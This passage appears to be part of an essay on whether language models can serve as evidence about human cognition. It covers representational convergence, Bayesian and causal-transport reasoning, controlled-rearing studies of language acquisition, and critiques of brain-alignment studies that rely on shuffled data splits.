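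Similarity between networks can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared LLMs with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Their average CKA similarity was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. According to the paper, the trained LLMs were most alike in how they represented their input, but this agreement did not extend to the later processing that produced their answers. This is a serious problem for inferring shared reasoning from shared representations.

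Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to make AI systems think or perform like people, which could cause networks to converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. All these studies also compare networks with one another, so they can't show that people represent the world in the same way. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the representation networks converge on, whatever drives networks towards it should also make them more similar to brain recordings.

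### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers have long had reason to doubt that matching abilities imply matching mechanisms. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued for multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental state could occur in physically different systems, much as one program can run on different computers. Jerry Fodor used it to defend psychology as a science that could not be reduced to neuroscience. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that if neural networks merely implemented a system of symbols and rules, they would be uninformative about thought itself.

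McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, accept the multiple realizability thesis but reject the idea that it makes brains or networks irrelevant to psychology. Chess can be played with wooden pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But someone working out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from noticing that the front-row pieces all have the same shape. Psychologists are in that observer's position. A network's internal activity may similarly suggest what its parts do, and so provide hypotheses about people.

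Multiple realisability means that a function can have more than one mechanism, and contravariance means that harder tasks leave fewer possible mechanisms, so the two are compatible. Whether a particular inference is justified depends on how many mechanisms remain and how much they differ at the level the conclusion is about. If every remaining mechanism uses the same steps on different hardware, studying a network can reveal the steps the mind uses.

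Researchers also disagree about how closely a network must correspond to a brain to explain what the brain does. Carl Craver and David Kaplan require the parts of an explanatory model to map onto parts of the real mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser version of this requirement by Cao and Yamins, which allows a more abstract mapping. Their example is a network whose layers correspond to stages of the primate visual system.

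### When the network has learned from us

LLMs raise a difficulty that octopus eyes do not, because LLMs learn by predicting what people wrote. If people who write about the Linda problem usually say that Linda is a feminist bank teller, an LLM can learn to predict that answer regardless of why people chose it.

The rival explanation to a shared process is that the LLM reproduces people's answers without the inference behind them. It may have memorised the puzzle along with the usual answer, or learned a looser pattern, such as that descriptions like Linda's often come before the word "feminist". But learning from human text can also produce a shared process if, as Ku and colleagues argue, predicting text sometimes requires something like the human inference.

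Even this sort of imitation is a reason to expect further matches, at least on questions like those people have already written about, but we can learn nothing from it about how people reach their answers.

### From a match to a shared process

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers who infer a shared process from a match risk committing a logical fallacy. They reconstruct the reasoning this way: if a network correlates with human data, it does what humans do; this network correlates with human data; therefore, it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin don't think anyone would explicitly accept the first premise. The reverse is more believable: if a network does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But the conclusion doesn't follow from that premise. Drawing it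 anyway is affirming the consequent, the same mistake as concluding that it has rained just because the street is wet.

Their example is two clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one is clockwork and the other digital. Someone reasoning from the first to the second might conclude that the digital clock needs winding. This inference could even satisfy Hesse's main condition for an argument from analogy, since winding helps cause the clockwork clock to show the time. It fails because the digital clock produces the same behaviour in a different way.

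Guest and Martin also object that researchers count successes but not failures. Changes to a photograph of a panda that are too small for a person to notice can make a network classify it as a gibbon, so in this respect the network doesn't do what humans do. If correlating with human data guaranteed doing what humans do, this failure would imply that the network doesn't correlate with human data. Researchers seldom draw that conclusion, and usually respond that the network needs improvement.

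The natural reply is that scientists rarely claim to have proved a shared process, only to have made it more probable. Let S be the hypothesis that the process is shared, I the hypothesis that the network is imitating, and M a match. If these are the only two possibilities, Bayes' theorem gives

P(S | M) = P(M | S) P(S) / [P(M | S) P(S) + P(M | I) P(I)].

A match between the two systems is stronger evidence of a shared process when imitation is less likely to produce the same match. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a shared process is 0.2 before the experiment, and that a shared process would produce a match 90% of the time. If imitation would produce a match 80% of the time, observing one raises the probability of a shared process only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22. If imitation would produce a match 10% of the time, the probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08),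 or about 0.69.

The same method applies to mismatches. In the first case, a mismatch lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.11, and in the second, to about 0.03. So a researcher who would treat a match as strong evidence for a shared process has to treat a mismatch as strong evidence against it.

The best experiments are therefore ones where imitation would probably fail. The original Linda problem is a poor choice because so many people have written about it. The 383 new problems that Richardson, Kearns and colleagues generated are better, although an LLM might still extend a pattern it learned from human errors on similar problems.

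Guest and Martin anticipate the probabilistic reply and argue that the same constraints apply to it, because its premises must also be true of the world. They add that inference to the best explanation works only if there are good explanations to choose from. The calculation above is vulnerable here because it omits the possibility that the network reached the same answer through a different process of its own, without imitating people. Suppose this third hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.3 and would produce a match half the time, which leaves 0.5 for imitation. Even if imitation would produce a match only 10% of the time, the probability of a shared process is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.05 + 0.15), or about 0.47 instead of 0.69.

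If a task is so hard that few solutions exist, two systems that give the same answers are more likely to have converged on the same solution. The hypothesis that they reached those answers by different routes then deserves a lower prior. I know of no reliable way to estimate that prior for the tasks psychologists usually set.

 Yamins and Nayebi themselves call for standard measures of how hard real tasks are.

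### Correcting for a known difference

Sometimes researchers know of a difference between LLMs and people and want to correct for it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a causal effect measured in one population allows researchers to calculate the effect in another, a property they call transportability. In a simple case, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

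P refers to the source and P\* to the target. do(x) means that an experimenter sets x instead of observing it, y is the outcome, and z is a characteristic that is more common in one population than in the other. The researcher measures y in the source separately for each value of z, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that value of z is in the target.

In one framing effect, people choose differently depending on whether a problem describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. The size of the effect is the difference in the share of participants who choose a given option under each wording. Suppose the effect is much smaller among participants who recognise the problem, and that LLMs recognise it far more often than people do.

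| Group | Framing effect | Share of LLM runs | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the problem | 0.05 | 90% | 20% |
| Do not recognise it | 0.30 | 10% | 80% |

The average effect in the LLM is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075. With the human proportions, the average is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25. A researcher who applied the LLM average to people without adjusting the proportions would underestimate the effect by 70%.

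The correction works only if the effect within each group is the same in LLMs and people. Suppose the effect in people who don't recognise the problem is 0.10. The true human average is then 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09, but the formula still gives 0.25, and nothing in the LLM data would reveal the error. The uncorrected estimate of 0.075 is closer to the true average.

The calculation also needs LLM runs in both groups. If the LLM recognised the problem every time, there would be no figure for the group that contains most people. The wording must also not affect who recognises the problem, or the proportions in each group would differ between the two versions of the experiment.

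It is easier to believe that effects are equal within groups when both populations are human. To assume this for an LLM and people, a researcher would need evidence about the processes that produce the effects, perhaps from comparative process tracing, or some other reason to expect the effects to be alike.

### Building theory into the network

The network's design might justify the inference. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that a generic network, designed with little theory and applied to a scientific problem, does not represent its target the way scientific models normally do. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, one variable stands for the number of predators and another for the number of prey, so ecologists can reason from parts of the model to parts of the world. Scientists assign no such meanings to the weights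 of a generic network and simply take its output as a conclusion about the target.

Some philosophers think representation requires a real relation between model and target, such as similarity. Kieval thinks generic networks fail this test because nobody establishes how their parts map onto the target. Other philosophers think a model represents whatever it allows people to draw justified conclusions about. Generic networks might pass that test, but Kieval worries that it would make representation trivial. He also doubts that analysing a trained network's internal activity is enough, since this mainly explains the network.

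His solution is to use knowledge of the target to restrict what the network can learn. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, includes a constraint based on the fact that the distance between two points can't exceed the length of a detour through a third point. Constraints like this give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the network has learned real structure in proteins.

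Kieval sets aside networks used as models of cognition, which he considers a special case, so his argument doesn't show that LLMs fail to represent human minds. But psychologists could take a similar approach. If the theory is that limited memory causes a particular error, a network with a comparable limit would be a better test of it than a general-purpose LLM that happens to make the same error.

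A complex network can also be useful in this way. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply to the worry that neuroscientists who adopt complex networks gain accurate predictions but lose understanding. They distinguish how easy a model is to understand from how much it can help scientists understand something else, and argue that a complicated network can be a good aid to understanding if researchers do the work of interpreting it. Interpreting the network doesn't remove what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, which Crook and Kästner also discuss. This is uncertainty about how a network's internal structure relates to the thing scientists want to explain.

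## Training networks on controlled input to test what can be learned

Researchers who train a small network themselves choose every sentence it learns from, whereas psychologists who tested GPT-3 could only guess whether the Linda problem was in its training text. The researchers start with random weights, remove one kind of sentence from the text or add another, and test what the network has learned.

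Biologists have long done this with animals. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported that kittens that had seen only vertical stripes later failed to respond to horizontal ones, and vice versa. Nobody could ethically do the same with a child's language. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, recount that the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II had children raised without any language to find out which language they knew from birth.

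Some linguists now call the network version of these experiments "controlled rearing". A kitten raised among stripes was born with much the same visual system as any other cat, so the result probably applies to cats in general. Generalizing from a network to children is harder, because researchers choose the network as well as its input, and neither has to resemble a child's mind or experience.

### The poverty of the stimulus

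English speakers turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into "Can the dog that is barking swim?" by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule, to move whichever auxiliary comes first, would produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?" For a short sentence such as "The dog can swim", the two rules give the same question. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that sentences for which the rules give different questions make up less than 0.1% of the speech addressed to children by one count, and 0.22% by another. Yet children consistently use the main-clause rule by about age four and a half.

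The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded from cases like this that children are born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. His reasoning, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is that what children hear fits many possible grammars, yet they all arrive at the right one, so something inborn must rule out the others. In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) point out a weakness in this argument, which is that it is very hard to judge what conclusions the evidence in a child's input supports.

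If a network without built-in grammar learns the main-clause rule from the amount and kind of language a child hears, then built-in grammar isn't necessary for learning the rule. Children might still have built-in grammar. As Warstadt and Bowman point out, learnable knowledge may still be innate, because an individual born with it has a head start.

### Why success proves more than failure

A network's success is informative about children only if the network had no important advantage over them. Call the set of things that help the network N and the set that help the child C. If extra help never hurts, then

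- success carries over from the network to the child when N ⊆ C (the child has everything the network had);
- failure carries over when C ⊆ N (the network had everything the child has).

Warstadt and Bowman give the example of testing whether people must hear triply embedded clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", to notice that "live" would be wrong at the end. The experimenter deletes all such sentences from a network's training text. If the network, which has never seen a girl or a lawyer, still detects the error, then children should be able to learn to notice it without those sentences too. But if the network fails, the missing sentences may not be the reason. Perhaps seeing one girl or several helps children learn how verbs change, and the network lacks that help.

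In practice, children and networks each have advantages the other lacks. Children see, touch and talk to people, and hear the melody of speech. Networks get punctuation, edited prose, an exact working memory and far more words. Warstadt and Bowman put a ten-year-old's experience at about 100 million words, ten times Trott's figure. Researchers can take text away from a network much more easily than they can give it a child's sensory and social experience, so Warstadt and Bowman expect a network's successes to be more useful than its failures.

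The strength of evidence from networks depends on the claim being tested. People who start a second language late usually learn it less well, and one explanation is that experience with the first language inevitably makes any learner less flexible. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that networks stay flexible much later in learning than people do. This is strong evidence that experience alone doesn't produce the effect in every learner, but only weak evidence that an innate mechanism produces it in people, because networks differ from people in many other ways.

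A network's design also makes some patterns easier to learn than others, even when no grammar is built in. Some linguists take the success of LLMs as evidence that children store examples and generalise by similarity, since a network has enough weights to memorise a great deal. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports results that fit the opposite view, that learners form abstract categories early. So even when a network clearly succeeds, we may not know what kind of learning produced the success.

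### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train networks on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, the first to also limit repetition, to the equivalent of ten passes through the text. Many entrants ordered the text from simple to complex, roughly as a child's input is ordered, but changes to the network's design or training objective worked better. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, on the overall score. The 2026 call for papers added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

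The usual grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from nine sets of experiments. GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, so a network can learn much of ordinary English grammar from text with about as many words as a child hears.

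But most of BLiMP covers constructions that children hear often, and the poverty of the stimulus argument is about rare ones. Yang and colleagues built a test of four classic cases. In one, "Who do you want to laugh?" can't be shortened to "Who do you wanna laugh?", though "wanna" is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" Nobody tells children this, but by about age four they judge such sentences as adults do. The researchers trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, to cover the range of estimates of how much children have heard by age five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech.

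A network of the GPT-2 design scored 65% after training on 10 million words, where guessing would score 50%. On questions like the one about the barking dog, it scored barely above chance however much text it was trained on. Yang and colleagues emphasise that networks beat chance with so little input, and see this as a challenge to the claim that innate syntax is the only possible route. Bazin and colleagues, who include the same experiments in their review, conclude that such networks have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown that innate grammar is necessary.

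Bazin and colleagues are right that a score of 65% does not refute the argument. The argument starts from the fact that children learn these rules reliably, so a network would have to learn them reliably too to be a counterexample. The score does show that the text contains some usable evidence, which weakens the premise that there is almost none. The networks also had more exposure than the word count suggests, because they went through the 100 million words ten times, which gave them the advantage of a billion words in total.

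Researchers have tried adding learning biases that networks might lack. Yang and colleagues tested three kinds, two of them specific to language. All three improved the networks' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the four classic cases. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) had more success on different tasks in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They took a Bayesian model, which starts with strong expectations about likely patterns, and transferred its biases into a network. The network could then learn artificial patterns from a few examples, and it handled recursion in English better than an ordinary network. If a network with a bias like this solved the classic cases, that would show that the bias is enough to solve them, but not that children have it.

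Bazin and colleagues also found that networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They argue that child-like input should have helped if networks learned as children do. The argument is suggestive at best, because children in some societies hear little speech directed at them and still learn to talk, and Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 networks learned more from their child-like text than from Wikipedia.

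Children can also see what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired the video with transcripts of what the people around him said. Given a word and four pictures from the videos, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It learned this from a small part of one child's experience, which counts against the claim that children need special constraints to connect such words with objects. But the transcripts had already divided the speech into words, and the test covered only 22 categories and no grammar.

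Later work has not shown that pictures make networks better at language. No entry beat the organisers' own networks in BabyLM's picture-and-text track in 2024. The only entry in 2025 scored 27 on the visual tests, against about 50 for the organisers' networks, and was also worse on language. One paper at the same workshop did report better results than the organisers' networks, and attributed the difficulty partly to the challenge's ready-made image data. For now, extra input that ought to help a network can hurt it, so the assumption behind Warstadt and Bowman's rule needs checking case by case.

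### Impossible languages

The languages children can't learn could be as revealing as the ones they can. No known language forms questions by reversing the word order of a sentence, or marks a verb by placing a marker three words after it. Many linguists believe that people are born unable to learn such languages in the normal way. Chomsky and others have argued that LLMs would learn them as easily as real languages, and so are uninformative about human language.

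In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on English and on altered versions of it, with words shuffled or reversed, or with grammatical markers placed by counting words. Perplexity, which measures how badly a network predicts text it hasn't seen, fell faster for real English. The researchers took this as evidence that a learner without built-in grammar can still favour possible human languages.

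Perplexity is a good measure here because most of the alterations rearrange a sentence by a reversible rule, so the altered text contains exactly as much information as the original. If S is a sentence, f the rearrangement and H the entropy, or average unpredictability, then H(f(S)) = H(S). A perfect predictor would reach the same perplexity on both texts, so any lasting difference must come from how easily the network learns each one.

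Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six alterations of each. Only 28 of the 54 comparisons favoured the real language, about the number expected by chance. Perplexity also differed more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Ziv et al. conclude that GPT-2 doesn't share the human biases that rule out impossible languages.

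The results behind the total of 28 varied with the type of alteration. When the alteration swapped neighbouring words throughout the sentence, the network favoured the real language in eight cases out of nine. When it reversed the whole sentence, or swapped only the first and third words, the network favoured the real language in two out of nine. Full reversal keeps the words of each phrase together, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly conflict with hierarchical structure. The network may therefore be sensitive to only some kinds of disruption. The comparison between languages is also demanding, since a network could slightly favour every real language over its altered versions and still fail.

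Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently from Kallini's group and used different training settings, and they admit that these choices could have reversed the results. They reply that a measure of human-like bias shouldn't depend so much on such choices. That is a fair criticism of the earlier conclusion, but it also applies to their own. Both groups used GPT-2, a 2019 design, so larger LLMs might behave differently. And if Ziv and colleagues are right, their result removes one piece of evidence against innate grammar but isn't evidence for it.

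### Predictions about how children learn verbs

A network can be useful to a linguist who makes no claim about innateness. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) follow McCloskey's proposal to treat networks like animal models, and use them to decide which experiments on children are worth running.

Misra and Kim studied verbs of giving. English allows both "Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna" and "Mikaylah gave Luna a treat". But "donate" allows only the first form, as in "I donated the book to the library", and children have to work out which verbs allow both. Misra and Kim trained small networks on 4.21 million words of speech to American children. They then taught the networks an invented verb, "pilked", from a sentence such as "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants", adjusting only the numbers that represent the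 new word. They measured the probability the networks assigned to "pilked" in the other form.

Before looking for anything new, the researchers checked whether the networks reproduced three findings from children. For example, children who hear a new verb in the "gave Luna a treat" form readily use it in the "gave a treat to Luna" form, but are more reluctant to do the reverse. The networks matched all three findings, though the test was modest because a match required only an effect in the right direction for two of them and no significant effect for the third.

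They then varied the sentence that introduced the verb in 756 ways for each form. They changed whether each noun phrase was a pronoun, whether it named something alive, whether the conversation had already mentioned it, and so on. Two hypotheses came out of this:

- Children will extend a new verb to the other form more readily if they first hear it in a sentence with a natural order, where short, familiar items such as "it" or "her" come before long, new ones.
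- The noun phrase straight after the verb will matter more than the next one. In the networks its effect was more than three times as large.

The first hypothesis came partly from adult speech, in which people are known to prefer that order. Misra and Kim scored the sentences by this preference and by 127 alternatives, and the preference best predicted the networks' behaviour. They also designed experiments for children, but the current version of their paper still describes both hypotheses as untested. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) also offers an untested hypothesis about people. Its networks learned which verbs resist the passive partly from how often each verb occurred in active and passive sentences, and people may do the same. Neither study adds to what is known about human learners until somebody runs the experiments.

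### Irrelevant, a replacement or a tool

Steven Piantadosi went much further, arguing in a 2023 paper quoted in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that LLMs undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". LLMs learn syntax by predicting words, without explicit rules, so in his view they challenge the core of Chomsky's approach. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything later argued that LLMs are better linguistic theories than the traditional ones because they predict more accurately which sentences people find acceptable.

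Critics such as Jordan Kodner and colleagues reply that LLMs need vastly more text than children do, and that predicting something well doesn't explain it. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well even though it wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Other linguists take a position between these camps and use networks as tools for testing theories. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Haruto Suzuki and Saku Sugawara call the three positions eliminativism, insulationism and conciliationism, and defend a version of the last.

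Studies that train networks on controlled input rely on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-possibly explanations, which show that something could come about in a certain way, and how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that really produces it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a famous how-possibly explanation of segregation. He placed two types of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own type. The grid became segregated even when he required only about a third of a counter's neighbours to match it. This undermined the belief that segregated cities must result from strong prejudice, but it did not show how any real city became segregated.

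Suzuki and Sugawara think current LLMs can give only how-possibly explanations of human language. For a how-actually explanation, the network would have to take in the same kind of input as people, reproduce their behaviour broadly, and have internal parts that correspond to the brain's. The difference in training text alone shows that standard LLMs don't explain how children actually learn.

The poverty of the stimulus argument concerns what a child could learn from tens of millions of words, so an LLM that learns grammar from trillions does not refute it. Networks trained on a child-sized amount of text have come close to adults on ordinary grammar, so they offer a how-possibly explanation of learning it. They have not reliably learned the classic cases, such as forming the question about the barking dog, so they can't yet show that these can be learned without built-in grammar. Piantadosi's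 conclusion therefore goes beyond the evidence, but so does the insulationists' claim that networks are irrelevant, since a future network could succeed.

Suzuki and Sugawara also place the two kinds of explanation on a continuum and describe BabyLM as a move towards the how-actually end. But giving a network about as much input as a child gets mainly makes the how-possibly explanation more credible, because the network could still learn in different steps from a child.

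## Predicting brain recordings from network activity

Researchers can't easily tell from people's behaviour alone what steps led to it, so many also study brain activity. They record a person's brain activity while the person reads, listens to or watches something, give the same material to a network, and test how well the network's internal activity predicts the recordings. The result is the network's brain predictivity, which many papers call "brain alignment". Some LLMs score so highly that researchers have concluded that brains, too, understand language by predicting what comes next. Some of the best-known evidence for that conclusion depended on how the researchers divided their data.

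### How a network gets its score

Suppose volunteers read a few hundred sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers record how strongly each voxel responds to each sentence. They then run the same sentences through an LLM and save the values of the units in one of its layers. The LLM produces a set of values for every token, but the scanner is too slow to separate the responses to individual words, so the researchers need a single set of values for each sentence. They might average the values across tokens or keep only those for the last token.

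Next, researchers fit a regression for each voxel to predict its response from a weighted sum of the unit values. Neuroscientists call the fitted regression an encoding model. It relies on a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a quantity in the network to a human measure. Here the assumption is that if a brain region represents the same information as the layer, some weighted sum of the layer's values will track the region's response.

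A layer of GPT-2 XL, an LLM that many of these studies use, has 1,600 units, while one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, ordinary regression can fit the recordings perfectly, including the noise, and then do badly on new sentences. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − Σ_j w_j x_ij)² + λ Σ_j w_j².

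Here y_i is the voxel's response to sentence i, and x_ij is the value of unit j for that sentence. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. If a single unit has values of −1, 0 and 1 for three sentences, and a voxel responds with −2, 0 and 2, the best weight is 4 / (2 + λ). Without a penalty the weight is 2, which fits perfectly, and with λ = 2 it shrinks to 1. The smaller weight fits these three sentences worse, but when there are hundreds of units and the recordings are noisy, shrinking the weights usually improves predictions for new sentences.

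The researchers then predict the responses to sentences they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation r between the predicted and actual responses. Even a perfect account of the brain would not reach r = 1, because the same sentence never produces exactly the same recording twice. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach with such unreliable data. Researchers often estimate it from how well other people's recordings predict a given person's, and then calculate

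normalised score = r / noise ceiling.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. For English listeners, the LLM LLaMA-2 had a raw score of 0.213 and the ceiling was 0.251, so its normalised score was 0.213 / 0.251, or about 0.85. A correlation of 0.213 corresponds to less than 5% of the variance in the recordings, so the high normalised score does not mean that the model accounts for nearly everything the brain was doing. A ceiling based on other people's brains also leaves out any response that is reliable in one person but not shared with others.

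The main alternative to regression is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which has no weights to fit. Researchers calculate how much the brain's responses differ for every pair of stimuli, do the same for the network's activity, and correlate the two sets of differences. A network scores well if, for example, a dog and a wolf produce similar activity in both systems and a dog and a teapot produce very different activity in both. RSA and regression often rank networks differently.

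### How predictivity became evidence about prediction

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that networks trained to recognise objects could predict responses in the higher visual cortex of monkeys. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, credit that work with starting the practice of comparing networks by how well they predict the brain. The comparisons were attractive because they seemed to let researchers test theories. If networks with a certain design or training task consistently predict the brain better, perhaps the brain has a similar design or learns from a similar task.

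Martin Schrimpf and colleagues applied this reasoning to language in 2021, in what became the most cited study of its kind. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues describe its three main results in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). GPT-2 XL gave the best predictions of the 43 networks, reaching 100% of the noise ceiling in one of three datasets. Networks that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain recordings better. Untrained transformers, with random weights, did surprisingly well.

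Schrimpf's group concluded that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how people understand language. This supports predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. The group also concluded that the transformer design itself might make a network's processing more like the brain's.

Other researchers looked for signs of a word in the brain before the person had heard it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes while people listened to a story. They reported that they could use a numerical representation of a word to predict brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), Caucheteux, Gramfort and King used fMRI recordings from 304 people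 listening to short stories. Adding representations of upcoming words to an LLM's activity improved their predictions of brain activity, and they took this as evidence that the brain predicts over several timescales.

### Shuffled and contiguous test data

Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study. In one, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. In another, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 sentences word by word. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

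Schrimpf's group had assigned items to the training and test sets at random, which is called a shuffled split, so sentences from the same passage could be split between the two sets. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the words, so a network can score well just by having similar activity for neighbouring sentences. A contiguous split avoids this by holding out whole passages, sentences or stories.

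To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about language. It assigns each item a list of numbers that resembles the lists for nearby items in the same passage and is unrelated to the lists for other passages. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. With contiguous splits, it scored zero because its lists for a held-out passage are unrelated to those in the training set.

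Two predictors can score equally well by explaining different parts of the data, so Hadidi and colleagues also calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's success the baseline could account for. If R² is the share of variance that a predictor explains in held-out data, the overlap is

1 − [R²(both together) − R²(baseline)] / R²(GPT-2 XL).

Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 8% of the variance, the baseline 10%, and the two together 11%. GPT-2 XL adds only 1 percentage point to the baseline, so the baseline accounts for the other 7 of GPT-2 XL's 8 points, or 87.5%. The real figures were over 80% for the passages, over 50% for the sentences and nearly 100% for the stories. Some of this overlap may still be related to language, because sentences from the same passage tend to be about the same thing, but nobody can separate that part from the rest with shuffled splits.

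With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL's scores fell but remained above zero, and several of the 2021 findings disappeared. Schrimpf's group had found that transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, predicted brain recordings better than transformers that use the words on both sides, but this advantage was no longer consistent. Networks that were better at predicting the next word also no longer predicted the recordings significantly better, unless the comparison included two much simpler systems that give each word the same list of numbers in every context. The ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers tended to reverse in two of the three datasets. For the passages, the early and late layers scored higher than the middle ones with shuffled splits, but lower with contiguous splits.

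The choice of tokens also affected the results. For the passages, left-to-right transformers significantly outperformed the others in 51% of comparisons when Hadidi and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, but in under 10% when they averaged or added up the tokens. Only the last token in a left-to-right network can reflect the whole sentence, so using it alone probably gives these networks an advantage.

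Hadidi and colleagues then asked how much simple features could explain once the splits were sound. They used word rate (the number of words in a sentence or short stretch of a story) and position (such as whether a sentence comes first or last in its passage). For the passages, they added GloVe, which represents each word as a fixed list of numbers.

| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's success explained by closeness in time, shuffled splits | Share explained by simple features, contiguous splits |
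|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | Over 80% | Over 85% (position, word rate and GloVe) |
| Sentences, electrodes | Over 50% | Over 80% (position and word rate) |
| Stories, fMRI | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% (position and word rate) |

For GPT-2 XL with random weights, position and word rate alone explained over 98% of the network's ability to predict brain recordings in every dataset. This removes the main reason to think the transformer design makes a network brain-like before training.

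### What survives

Some of the resemblance between trained LLMs and brains held up. Networks that use context consistently predicted brain recordings better than systems with fixed word lists. For the passages, GPT-2 XL also scored significantly higher than the simple features with two of the three ways of combining tokens, though it added significant information in only about 3% of voxels.

Hadidi and colleagues also acknowledge two reasons their analysis may underestimate LLMs. With so few recordings, a regression with thousands of weights is at a disadvantage against one with a handful. A position signal may also partly reflect comprehension, because in the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader puts the meaning together.

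Nastase (2025) reviewed an earlier version of the paper in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*. He agreed with its criticisms of the 2021 study but worried that readers would apply them to the whole field. He checked a selection of well-known papers from several laboratories and found that they had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. The published version supports his concern, since only one of the 28 studies it reviews on other datasets used shuffled splits.

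Nastase also objected that the three datasets are small and unusual. Two of them contain only isolated sentences or short passages, which may give an LLM little chance to show an advantage. He pointed out that Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found a correlation between how well networks predict words and how well they predict brain recordings, using data from about 100 people, and that another group had found it with five hours of stories per listener. The published paper describes the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive. Some studies find the correlation only among networks of the same type, and Caucheteux and King also found that it can break down late in training.

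He was also concerned about the choice of voxels. The study covered only the language network, a set of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. A region can respond strongly to all sentences but vary little between them, and an LLM can predict only the variation. The simple features may predict responses unusually well in these regions.

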